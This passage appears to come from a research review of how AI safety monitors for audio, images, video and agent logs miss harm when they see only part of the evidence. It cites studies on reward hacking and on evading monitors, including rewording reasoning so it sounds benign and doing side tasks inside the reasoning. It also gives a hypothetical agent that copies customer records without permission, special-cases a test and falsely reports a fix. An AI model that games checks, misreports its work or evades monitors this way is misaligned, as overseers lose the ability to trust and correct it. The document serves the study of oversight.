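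The researchers ran every script twice on OpenAI's gpt-realtime model, once with spoken replies and once with written ones, which gave 532 replies. A synthetic voice read the user's lines in both versions. GPT-4o read the text of each reply and judged whether the model had accepted the final request. It judged that the model had accepted in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the written ones, a difference well within chance. Most of the gap came from the scripts about self-harm and suicide, but there were only eight of those.

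The spoken replies to the final request did sound different from those in the first three turns. They were on average 4.5 seconds shorter, 0.4 words per second faster, 4.7 hertz lower in pitch and 1.5 decibels quieter. Kim and colleagues also combined loudness and variation in pitch into a rough index of warmth, which also fell. They conclude that the voice did not become warmer when the user asked for closeness, and that an audit of the transcript would miss the shift.

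A transcript would show that a reply was short, but not that it was quiet or low in pitch. It is less clear whether the shift matters to a listener. The early turns asked for information and the last made a personal request, so some of the change in sound may reflect different wording. Two people who listened to 30 clips agreed poorly on how warm each one was, and they noted warmth mainly in later turns, which doesn't fit the falling index. The experiment used scripts instead of human users, so it could not measure harm to anyone.

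### Small transcription errors can have large effects

Transcription can lose evidence in the words as well as the tone. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, measured how this affects a safety monitor. They started with 100 harmless synthetic spoken conversations of three to ten turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it harmful, and a speech generator produced the new version in the original speaker's voice.

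The rewritten turns covered eight categories: hate, harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm, deception, dangerous activities and a general category. Each category had five levels of severity, from a barely noticeable hint to explicit violence or danger. The resulting 24,000 conversations each differed from a harmless original in a single turn. Five people who checked a sample of 160 conversations flagged 97% of the harmful ones on average, but also 15% of the harmless ones.

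Each monitor gave a conversation a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 means completely safe. Ivry and Watanabe defined *sensitivity* as the smallest average drop in that score at any level of severity:

sensitivity = the minimum of (s₀ − sᵢ) for i = 1, …, 5

Here s₀ is the average score of the harmless originals and sᵢ is the average score at severity level i. If a monitor gives harmless conversations 0.8 on average, the mildest harmful ones 0.6 and more severe ones less than that, its sensitivity is 0.2. A value of zero or below means that, for at least one severity level, the monitor rated the harmful conversations at least as safe as the originals on average. This differs from the usual meaning of sensitivity, the share of bad cases that a test catches, so a value of 0.457 here does not mean that the monitor caught 46% of the harmful conversations.

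The text-only monitor, Llama-3.1-8B, had a sensitivity of 0.457 when it read the exact script. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 with transcripts from Whisper-Large, a widely used transcription model, even though Whisper mistranscribed only 1.95% of the words in harmful turns. The researchers tried five prompts and used the most effective one for each type of transcript, so a badly suited prompt is unlikely to explain the drop.

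Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the evidence of harm is in a few words, so a single transcription error can erase it. The word error rate does not show this, because it counts every word equally. Leaving "not" out of "do not take these pills together" counts as one error, the same as leaving out "these".

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If errors fall at random and a turn has 20 words, Whisper-Large's word error rate of 1.95% would put at least one error in about a third of turns, and the smaller Whisper-Base's rate of 5.27% would do so in about two-thirds. Yet the monitor's sensitivity was slightly higher with Whisper-Base's transcripts, at 0.288, so the number of errors can't be the main cause. Both versions of Whisper may get the same important words wrong, or the monitor may be reacting to something else their transcripts share, such as punctuation.

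The monitor reacted less strongly, but it still put 92% of the pairs of severity levels in the right order, compared with 94% when it read the script. A larger weakness was that, even with the exact script, its sensitivity differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the harmful turn came first or last in the conversation.

Transcription models also add words that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the transcription model Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio, and 38% of these additions included harmful material, such as violence or false claims of authority. The additions were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech.

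An invented threat in the transcript would make a monitor stop a harmless reply. An invented pleasantry could be worse if the listener heard a scream at that point, because the monitor would see ordinary text and no sign that anything was missing. A voice assistant's clear, fluent speech may lead to less invented text than the recordings in that study did. The chained pipelines described earlier avoid the problem.

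### Does hearing the audio help?

A monitor that receives the audio has evidence that a transcript lacks, but it may not use that evidence well. Ivry and Watanabe used their conversations to test six models that accept both audio and text. The table shows each model's sensitivity with the exact script, with the audio, and with both.

| Monitor | Script only | Audio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
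| MERaLiON-2 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |

Audio helped Qwen2.5-Omni and made little difference to Gemini. MiniCPM-o rated some groups of harmful conversations as safer than the originals, whatever input it received.

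The results for individual models deserve caution because the paper also gives figures from its full collection for MERaLiON, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio, and doesn't explain why they differ from the ones above. In that set, MERaLiON did best with audio alone, at 0.23, while Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.15 with audio and 0.28 with the script. Neither set shows a general benefit from adding sound, and no audio model came close to the text-only monitor's 0.457 with the exact script. Audio Flamingo 3 roughly matched the text-only monitor when that monitor used Whisper transcripts instead.

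The test favors text, because GPT-4o introduced the harm by rewriting words. Adding audio to the transcript still improved some of the monitors' judgments. The share of severity levels they ranked correctly rose from about 61% to 76% for deception and from 54% to 71% for hate.

Ivry and Watanabe tested whether the monitors responded to tone or only to the spoken words. They masked the words by reversing the sound in 160-millisecond pieces, which makes speech unintelligible but preserves its duration and changes in loudness. Some effects of delivery survived the masking. MERaLiON's sensitivity fell by 0.055 with clear audio and by 0.088 with masked audio, so it was responding to more than words, but this response did not improve its detection of harm. The sensitivity of Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 barely changed.

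*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduced VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about clips in which the words misdescribe the voice. In one clip, an elderly-sounding speaker claims to be a child, and the model has to choose the speaker's likely age. Across 12 audio models, the answers matched the sound 15% of the time and the misleading words 64% of the time. Random guessing would have matched the sound more often, since most questions had four options.

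GPT-4o Audio followed the words in 82% of cases and the sound in 9%. When Pang and colleagues played the clips backwards, which made the words unintelligible but kept qualities such as pitch and loudness, the model's accuracy rose to 44%. It could evidently get some of the relevant information from the sound, but it prioritized the words when they were available. A monitor with the same tendency might accept "I'm only joking" even when the speaker's tone made it plain that they were serious.

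Researchers have found the unused information inside the models by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a quality of the voice from a model's internal signals. Pang and colleagues report that probes on Audio Flamingo 3 identified these qualities far more accurately than the model's own answers did, although some information was lost between the audio component and the language model. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) reports that probes could still recover acoustic information at the last stage of the language model, even when the model's answers were poor. These results resemble the utilization gap that Xu measured in text monitors.

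VoxParadox is an extreme test, since few people announce a false age, but the same bias appears in other settings. *When Text Misleads* (2026) tested audio models on dialogues where the speech and the transcript pointed to different answers. The models were right 34% to 47% of the time and chose the answer suggested by the transcript 30% to 40% of the time. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that six models tended to call a speaker's emotion neutral when the words were neutral, and performed close to chance when they had to rely on nonverbal sound.

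Access to audio can also cause false alarms. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested whether models could tell from the voice alone that a person reading a neutral sentence was in pain. All performed at chance. Most answered "no pain" almost every time, but gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the clips from speakers who had none. The models rarely reported pain when given only the text of the same sentences.

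Newer models are better at some of this, but their performance depends on the cue. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants with requests that were harmless as text but risky in context. In some, a child asks how to change a ceiling light bulb, or a person with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. In others, background voices reveal that someone could overhear a private conversation. The table shows how often three models answered directly, without a warning or refusal.

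| Cue in the audio | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Slurred speech | 95% | 58% | 24% |
| Other people within earshot | 92% | 27% | 6% |

Unfamiliar rules do not fully explain the assistants' failures. When Wang and colleagues described the voice in words, the most cautious of three text models answered directly in only 7.5% of cases with a child's voice and 0% with slurred speech. On the same audio, most assistants also recognized the signs of a child more often than they acted on them. A monitor model might do better if its instructions named the cues to listen for, as Xu's text monitors improved when told what to check. But a monitor that reads only the transcript would have no reason to question the assistant's answer.

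Retraining can correct much of the bias toward words. Pang and colleagues gave the language model access to earlier stages of the audio processing, which retain more of the sound, and trained it to prefer answers that the sound supports. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on VoxParadox, which they had not used in training, rose from 17% to 65%, and the share of its answers that followed the misleading words fell from 69% to 26%.

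*When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) reports similar gains on clips whose tone conflicts with their words. Training raised the share of clips in which three open models correctly identified both the tone and the literal meaning from 21–32% to 67–68%, without making their transcription worse. The models were tested on the same kind of clip they trained on, so they could do worse on natural speech.

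Adjusting models without retraining them has been less successful. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tried to amplify the audio signal inside existing models and found no setting that made their answers follow the sound. One of the techniques also failed on the task it was designed for, so the result is weak evidence about why the models favor words.

### Checking sound and words separately

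Instead of relying on one model to weigh the sound against the words, the system described in *AudioGuard* examines them separately. Its sound classifier looks for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and noises such as gunfire, screams or breaking glass. Its transcript classifier labels the words as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm. Written rules then combine the two sets of scores. A rule for the erotic story in the earlier example might be:

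block if child's voice ≥ 0.5 and sexual content ≥ 0.5

An operator can change such a rule without retraining either classifier, and can see which scores triggered a block. With the thresholds at 0.5, the system averaged 87% accuracy on AudioSafetyBench, but at 0.1 or 0.9 its accuracy was 40% or less.

On the benchmark's speech clips, AudioGuard got both the voice and the content right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Gemini 3 and 29% for GPT-Audio. Background noise reduced AudioGuard's score to 79%. Much of its lead comes from naming people, because the rival models had to identify the celebrity who seemed to be speaking. Gemini 3 judged the content alone correctly on 93% of the same clips.

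A low score for naming voices may reflect a deliberate safeguard. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people from their voices, to protect privacy, and the model complied in 98% of test cases. If GPT-Audio received similar training, the benchmark would count declining to name a speaker as an error. On four outside test sets where the speaker's identity mattered less, AudioGuard led the best rival by only one to six percentage points.

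Some of the published figures conflict. On clips from a test of the speech generator ElevenLabs, *AudioGuard* reports 89% accuracy for sound and content together but 79% for sound alone. An answer counts as correct in the first figure only if the sound part is right, so the first figure can't be higher than the second if both come from the same clips and settings. The evidence therefore supports the general design of separate checks better than it supports the exact size of the improvement.

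The design also covers only the sounds its developers chose to label. AudioGuard's categories include gunfire but not sarcasm or a threatening tone. In the opening example of the menacing voice assistant, the system could detect the gunfire but would have no label for the tone.

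## What do image and video monitors miss?

Image and video monitors also often check a reduced version of the output. Suppose an image generator draws a poster in which a cartoon bear tells children that a double dose of cough syrup is fun. A caption such as "a cartoon bear holding a bottle" leaves out the advice. Text-extraction software keeps the advice but leaves out the bear that makes it appealing to children. A low-resolution copy keeps the bear but may make small print illegible.

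For video, a monitor may receive only a handful of sampled frames and a transcript of the soundtrack.

### What the checks on current generators read

Companies publish little about this. The table summarizes what OpenAI and Google disclose about checks on finished images and videos.

| Generator | What the output check reads | What the company does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | Video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts | How many frames, and whether any check uses the sound itself |
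| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | The final image | The resolution, and whether the monitor rereads the prompt alongside the final image |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | "Advanced production filters" | What the filters read |
| Veo (Google) | Not disclosed, although filters withhold some finished videos | Whether the filters read frames, whole clips or sound |

The Google entries come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) and Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*. OpenAI has discontinued Sora 2. According to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app closed in April 2026 and developer access was due to end that September.

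In OpenAI's own tests, Sora 2's checks blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category, and passed at least 94.6% of harmless ones. OpenAI does not explain how graders decided which videos were unsafe, and any harm the graders overlooked would not count as a miss.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that users would still have seen an unsafe image for 1.09% of these prompts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a later card for version 2.6.

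OpenAI's free moderation model for outside developers can detect violence, self-harm and most sexual content in pictures, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It checks only text for hate, harassment, instructions for crime and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's accuracy figures for the model also cover only text.

### Harm that arises from a combination

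A sentence and a picture that are harmless separately can be an insult together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), a test set from Facebook's AI researchers, gives the example of "love the way you smell today" printed over a photograph of a skunk. If the photograph shows roses instead, the same sentence is a compliment. The researchers collected such replacements, which they called *benign confounders*, so that no system could do well using only the words or only the picture.

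According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), 40% of the memes in the development and test sets are hateful only when text and picture are combined, and 10% are hateful in one part alone. Another 20% are harmless memes that share their text with a hateful one, 20% are harmless memes that share their picture with one, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. If each harmless meme that shares its text or picture has its own hateful partner in the set, a text-only monitor receives 20 pairs with identical text in every 100 memes. It can get only one meme in each pair right, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. The same limit applies to a picture-only monitor.

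Many models fail to connect an image with its caption even when they are given both. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built MuPHI, a test set of 1,630 captioned images. They generated the pictures with an image model, printed captions on them, and made harmless versions by changing only the caption. They scored models by macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms for the harmful and harmless groups and is about 50 for guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 81, while six open models scored between 46 and 67.

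Most of the open models could describe the picture and text they were shown, but they often missed the harm in the combination. One model correctly described banknotes coming out of a machine and the caption "look like a million bucks", but treated the caption as a harmless idiom and missed the reference to counterfeiting. A separate language model graded the open models' explanations for 96 examples. At least 87.5% of the explanations described the picture and text adequately, but only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and instructions, explained why the combination was harmful.

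Telling the models to describe each part before considering the parts together raised the open models' scores to between 63 and 76, but lowered GPT-5.5's to 78. An accurate caption and the exact text may therefore not be enough, because the monitor still has to work out what they mean together.

Training a monitor on labeled examples helps mainly with material similar to those examples. One meme detector scored 81 on the collection that supplied its training examples but 47 on another collection, Hateful Memes. Saha and colleagues instead rewarded models for connecting evidence in the image with evidence in the text. This raised scores in 81% of their tests on unfamiliar collections, by an average of 2.5 points.

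Hateful Memes represents content that people upload. A generator made MuPHI's pictures, but the researchers chose the captions, so neither test measures how often a generator produces such a combination of picture and caption by itself.

### Images that are harmful because of their use

Some images show nothing shocking but help someone do harm, such as a forged record, a fake login page or a diagram of a dangerous procedure. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 669 requests for such images on 11 generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. The researchers then ran safety detectors on 500 of the resulting images, all of which human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and on 200 harmless images of the same types.

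| Detector | What it read | Harmful images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five dedicated safety detectors | Image | 1.6% to 44.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, one of the five | Image and the user's prompt | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | Image | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate questions about each harmful use | Image | 90.8% |

Llama Guard 4 caught only 14.6% of the harmful images when it saw the image alone, and adding the prompt nearly tripled that rate. A prompt can reveal an image's purpose when the image itself may not. But most of the missed harms were detectable without the prompt, since GPT-5.4 caught nine in ten from the image when its instructions specified what to look for. This took an average of 1.57 model calls per image instead of one. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the 200 harmless images, though with a sample that size its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about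 1.5%.

OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 show a similar contrast. With the main version of the model, 10.2% of the test prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing led to a block and 2.86% led to a visible unsafe image. Unsafe images made up 22% of those two outcomes combined, compared with 0.6% for sexual content. This suggests that the system as a whole is better at stopping images whose harm is obvious. These figures are not miss rates for the output check, because blocks can happen before the system draws an image.

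### The gaps between sampled frames

A video monitor that reads evenly spaced frames can miss a short event entirely. Let s be the time between sampled frames and L the length of a harmful segment that starts at a random moment. The wait from the start of the segment to the next sampled frame is equally likely to be anything from 0 to s, and the monitor misses the segment if that wait is longer than L. Ignoring small effects at the ends of the video,

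chance of a miss = 1 − L/s if L is less than s, and 0 otherwise

Many video models read the same number of frames from a video of any length, so longer videos have longer gaps between the frames read. The table assumes 16 frames, including the first and last.

| Length of video | Time between frames | Chance of missing 1 second | Chance of missing 4 seconds | Frames needed to be sure of catching 4 seconds |
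|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8 seconds | 88% | 50% | 31 |
| 10 minutes | 40 seconds | 98% | 90% | 151 |
| 1 hour | 4 minutes | 99.6% | 98% | 901 |

"Catching" a segment here means sampling at least one frame from it, but the monitor must still recognize what that frame shows. If it does so 80% of the time, its chance of detecting a four-second segment in the two-minute video is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

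### Harm that no single frame shows

Checking every frame closes these gaps, but a monitor that judges each frame separately can still miss harm that is apparent only from the sequence. A still of a person with one leg over a railing could show someone climbing to safety or about to jump.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, measured both problems in generated video. They used open video generators and a filter built from public tools. The filter scored eight of each clip's 97 frames and blocked the clip if any score was too high. A separate model was given eight frames in order and judged whether the clip was harmful. In the main experiment, 107 clips that this model judged harmful passed the filter. Scoring all 97 frames caught 35 of them, but every frame of the other 72 passed.

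If a filter scores each frame of a clip separately and uses only the highest score, shuffling the frames doesn't change its result. The filter therefore treats a harmful clip and its shuffled copy alike, even if the copy is harmless. Its accuracy at telling the two apart is 50% at any threshold.

The researchers also asked 110 people to rate 61 of the clips that had passed the filter, along with harmless clips. Each person saw the material in only one form.

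| What people saw | Share of ratings that would block the clip |
|---|---|
| The video in its original order | 70.6% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% |
| The video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% |

People rated harmless videos as bad enough to block about 5% of the time. The result for eight stills shows that sampling had preserved most of the evidence. The filter missed this evidence because it scored the stills one at a time.

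An experimental detector that considered the order of frames ranked a harmful clip above its shuffled copy 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. The same kind of model had helped select the harmful clips, so this result could overstate the detector's accuracy, and the researchers did not measure its false alarms. They also calibrated the original filter on only 30 harmless clips and did not test a commercial service. The experiment shows that judging frames separately is a weakness, but not how often it matters in a real product.

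The share of generated clips that passed the filter but that the judging model still rated harmful also varied by type of harm. It was 12.5% when the benchmark described an action that unfolds in stages, and zero when the harm depended on an unusual association between elements of a scene.

### Harm that video models receive but don't report

A monitor that reads several frames together can still fail to report what they show. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on existing footage, not generated video. The researchers inserted violent, criminal or pornographic material into 200 ordinary videos and asked five open models whether each video contained that type of content. The omission rate is the share of edited videos for which a model answered no.

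| How the harmful material appeared | Average omission rate, by model |
|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds | 93% to 100% |
| In a corner throughout, at a fifth of the frame's width and height | 71% to 99% |
| As a half-transparent layer over the whole video | 76% to 100% |

The three conditions help separate the causes. *Sampling* can explain many of the failures with the four-second clips, but probably not all. In a two-minute video, a four-second clip would fall between frames about 77% of the time for a model that reads eight frames, 50% for one that reads 16, and almost never for one that reads 32. One of the five models, ShareGPT4Video, chose frames by their content instead of at fixed intervals and still missed 98% of the clips.

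Sampling can't explain the failures with corner pictures, because every frame contained one. *Compression* is a likely cause. Video models divide each frame into a grid and turn each cell into a token, and many then merge neighboring cells to save computation. A corner picture the size of those in the test covers about eight cells of a 14-by-14 grid, but only about two after the model reduces the grid to 7 by 7. LLaVA-Video's omission rate fell below 20% only when the inserted picture was at least half the frame's width and half its height.

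The transparent layer filled every frame, so sampling and the loss of small details don't explain those failures well. Cao, Song and colleagues attribute them to poor use of the visual evidence. They tested this by comparing LLaVA-Video with its own image encoder, which converts frames into signals for the language model. A classifier using those signals identified considerably more of the harmful videos than the full model did, although a classifier built for one task has an advantage over a model answering a general question. Speech models have a similar problem.

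The omission rates call for some caution because they count only harmful videos, so a model that always answered no would score 100%. LLaVA-Video did well on harmless videos too, but the researchers do not report that check for the other four models. All five models are small by current standards, and newer ones may do better. But answering a direct question about violence is probably easier than writing a caption without being told what to look for. Even a correct yes could be misleading. In nine examples where a model detected the harm, it never gave the right time for the harm, and it often described something harmless from the original video.

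### What closer checking recovers and costs

The effect of a monitor's delay is easy to measure in live video, because viewers see harmful frames while the monitor is still working. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, tested monitors on a generator that shows each short chunk of video as soon as it is ready. Each video lasted five seconds and had 81 frames. The researchers counted how many harmful frames viewers would see before the monitor stopped the video.

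| Monitor | Harmful frames shown per unsafe request | Frames checked per harmless video | Checking time per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, 2 frames a second | 12.1 | 11.0 | 2.24 seconds |
| Image classifiers, 16 frames a second | 9.4 | 80.3 | 4.55 seconds |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.9 | 80.1 | 1.85 seconds |
| Video model on selected chunks | 2.4 | 5.3 | 0.56 seconds |

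Checking eight times as many frames per second with the image classifiers doubled the checking time but prevented fewer than three additional harmful frames. A model that processed each chunk as a clip let through about a tenth as many harmful frames as the image classifiers and took less time. Generating each video took about 13 seconds, and even the slowest check took less than half as long.

The option that used the least compute had a small program read the generator's internal signals and pick out suspicious chunks for the video model. Picking a similar number of chunks at random left 37.2 harmful frames, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right chunks. A monitor that receives only the finished video could not use this method, because the video does not include the internal signals.

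The image classifiers did better than the video model when requests did not name any harm. On 509 such requests, checking two frames a second with the classifiers left 2.1 harmful frames on average, while running the video model on selected chunks left 3.3. The researchers attribute this to most of the harm being visible in a single frame. Harm also sometimes appeared unprompted. An automatic judge found it in 24% of videos made from 130 plainly innocent requests on risky subjects, and in 2.7% of videos made from ordinary requests.

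The automatic judge included the same video model that served as a monitor, so its verdicts could have favored that model. Cao, Ding and colleagues therefore had people review 70 complete videos. Based on their judgments, viewers would have seen 48.6 harmful frames without a monitor, 3.1 with selective checking and 1.2 with the video model on every chunk. The reviewers saw six stills per chunk instead of the moving video, so they could have missed some harm too. All three video studies described here have the same lead author, Yuxin Cao, and none tested a commercial generator's filters.

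## What does a monitor lose when it sees only actions, summaries or part of a record?

An AI agent's record can include its messages, its reasoning, the commands it ran, their results and the files it changed. A monitor often reads only some of this.

Suppose a company asks a programming agent to fix a function that rounds invoice totals incorrectly. To test its code, the agent copies a file of real customer records into a temporary folder without authorization. It then reasons that a proper fix would take too long, and adds a line that returns the expected total for the one invoice in the automated test. The test passes. The agent deletes the copied records and tells the user that it has fixed the rounding. The table shows what six views of this run might contain.

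| View | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | The copied records, the special case, the reason for it and the false report | Nothing the agent wrote or did |
| Tool calls only | The commands that copied and deleted the records, and the edit | The reason for the edit and the report to the user |
| Code diff (the lines added and removed) | The special case for one invoice | The copied records and the reason for the edit |
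| Final answer | A claim that the rounding now works | Any sign that the claim is false |
| Reasoning summary | Perhaps "looked into the rounding and updated the function" | Perhaps the decision to skip the proper fix |
| Shortened log | Perhaps "opened 14 files, edited one, ran the tests" | Perhaps which files the agent opened |

The diff is a quick way to find the special case, but it doesn't show the copied records. An operator knows in advance what a diff omits. The omissions in a summary or a shortened log vary from run to run, because they depend on what the summarizer selects as important.

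### Actions, reasoning or both

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025, treats monitorability as a property of an agent and a monitor together. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three types. An *intervention* test changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and measures whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. A *process* test measures whether the monitor can tell which of a few possible methods the model used to solve a problem. An *outcome-property* test measures whether the monitor can identify a feature of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

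The researchers' score, g-mean², multiplies two rates that balanced accuracy averages:

g-mean² = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases passed

A monitor that approves everything scores 0, compared with 50% for balanced accuracy, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Reading the chain of thought helped monitors substantially, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly. The researchers found that using the small model instead made monitoring easier but took more computing power.

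How much a chain of thought reveals depends only partly on its length. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compared the open model gpt-oss-20b with a modified version whose reasoning was harder to monitor, even when nobody had told it to hide anything. The modified version wrote less on some tests, which explained part of the difference. But its chains of thought also revealed less than the original's when they were of similar length, apparently because it did side tasks without mentioning them.

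To measure how much monitors gain from reading an agent's reasoning, METR gave agents a software task and a second task to complete without alerting the monitor. It set each monitor's threshold so that 5% of innocent runs caused a false alarm. Among runs in which GPT-5 completed the second task, monitors caught 52% on average without its reasoning and 80% with it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, balanced accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 87.5%, and g-mean² from 0.49 to 0.76.

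When GPT-5 was the monitor, it tended to fail in runs where the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning, because the only visible action might be writing a number to a file. METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and it had not trained or specially prompted the agents to be good at concealment.

In 2025, OpenAI also found that monitors caught far more cheating when they read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI expected this advantage to grow as agents' work became more complex. For example, a deliberate bug in 10,000 lines of new code is hard to find unless the agent has written in its reasoning that it is planting one. The advantage depends on agents continuing to write down such plans. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make monitoring work are weakening.

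An average can hide how much an agent's reasoning matters to a monitor in particular cases. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) studied 1,095 runs of *reward hacking*, in which an agent passed a task's automatic check without doing the intended work. The dataset's creators had found that removing the reasoning lowered a monitor's AUC from 0.97 to 0.92. AUC is the probability that a monitor rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

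That drop looks small because about 77% of the hacks were evident from the actions. In the other 23%, a monitor that saw only the actions missed the hack, but one that read the reasoning caught it. That share depends on the monitors and thresholds, and it ranged from about 10% to 44% in other versions of the analysis.

Monitors needed the reasoning to detect 34% of the hacks that left work undone or only partly done, compared with 9% of those that tampered with a program or a measurement. Tampering requires a command that a monitor can see, whereas skipped work may leave no trace in the commands. In a controlled test, rewording the reasoning to sound well-intentioned made monitors miss most of the hacks that they needed the reasoning to detect, although the actions were unchanged.

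### What a trusted answer adds

A monitor may also receive information about whether the agent's conclusion is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps a monitor check the reasoning or only the conclusion. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had the wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way. Those 24 resemble reward hacks in that the result looks fine and only the process is faulty.

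Eight monitor models judged whether each solution contained an error. The researchers always showed them the solution's final answer but varied what other information they provided.

| Reference answer given to the monitor | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7% |
| Correct, but described as unverified | 71.2% |
| Correct, and described as known to be correct | 79.6% |

When monitors had the trusted answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty argument, the share fell by 8 points, which could be chance in so small a group. A program that compared only final answers with the reference would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 88.8%, higher than the monitors' average, but it would miss all 24 solutions with right answers and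 faulty arguments.

The researchers then told seven of the monitors that each solution's wrong answer was correct. Monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no reference. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest monitor without a reference, fell from 83% to 19%. Monitors had previously found the exact first error in 177 of these cases, but they approved 98 of them when given the false reference.

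Monitors also reported nonexistent errors when given a wrong reference answer. For sound solutions, a wrong reference raised flagging by 58 points, and in 83% of the new alarms the monitors blamed a step before the conclusion. Bad references also occur in practice. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the benchmark's questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective.

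### Judging before the end

Monitors in most of these tests read a finished record. To stop a harmful action, a monitor has to flag it before it happens, without seeing the rest of the run. Yeadon and colleagues approximated this by showing monitors one step of a solution at a time, with later steps hidden. If a monitor flagged any step, the whole solution counted as flagged.

| | Whole solution | One step at a time |
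|---|---|---|
| Mean balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Faulty solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| Faulty solutions with the first error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |

One likely reason for the lower scores is that later steps can reveal an earlier mistake, for example when a calculation ends in an impossible value. Repeated decisions also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a harmless step with probability q, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

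1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 3%, that is about 31% for 12 steps and 95% for 100. The weakest monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged about 82% of the sound solutions when it judged them step by step, and even more when it read them whole. Fable 5 flagged only about 3% step by step, so repeated checking doesn't have to produce many false alarms. The average figures suggest that additional misses caused most of the overall drop.

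The difference of 2.3 points is small, and the test changed several things at once, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by monitoring in real time. But good results on finished records may overstate how well a monitor can intervene. In the invoice example, a monitor that checks each command might let the agent copy the customer records because the agent seems to be preparing test data. The later deletion makes the copying look more suspicious, but by then the agent has already used the records. An alarm at that point would help an investigation but not prevent the misuse.

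*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found larger problems when monitors read an agent's reasoning as it unfolded and judged whether the agent was about to leak a secret. One monitor scored 0.60 and another 0.36, where 0.5 is chance, so the second tended to rate leaking runs as safer than harmless ones. A probe trained on the model's internal signals for the same reasoning scored 0.93. The researchers masked the secret wherever it appeared in the text so the monitors could not look for it.

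### Summaries of the reasoning

Outside monitors often see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared Claude's summaries with the underlying reasoning and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long. Some also changed the meaning. In one, a value that the model had only tentatively recalled became a definite statement. Others presented the model's check of an answer it already had as an independent derivation. One covered only the end of the reasoning, where the model was deciding how to format its answer, and left out all the mathematics.

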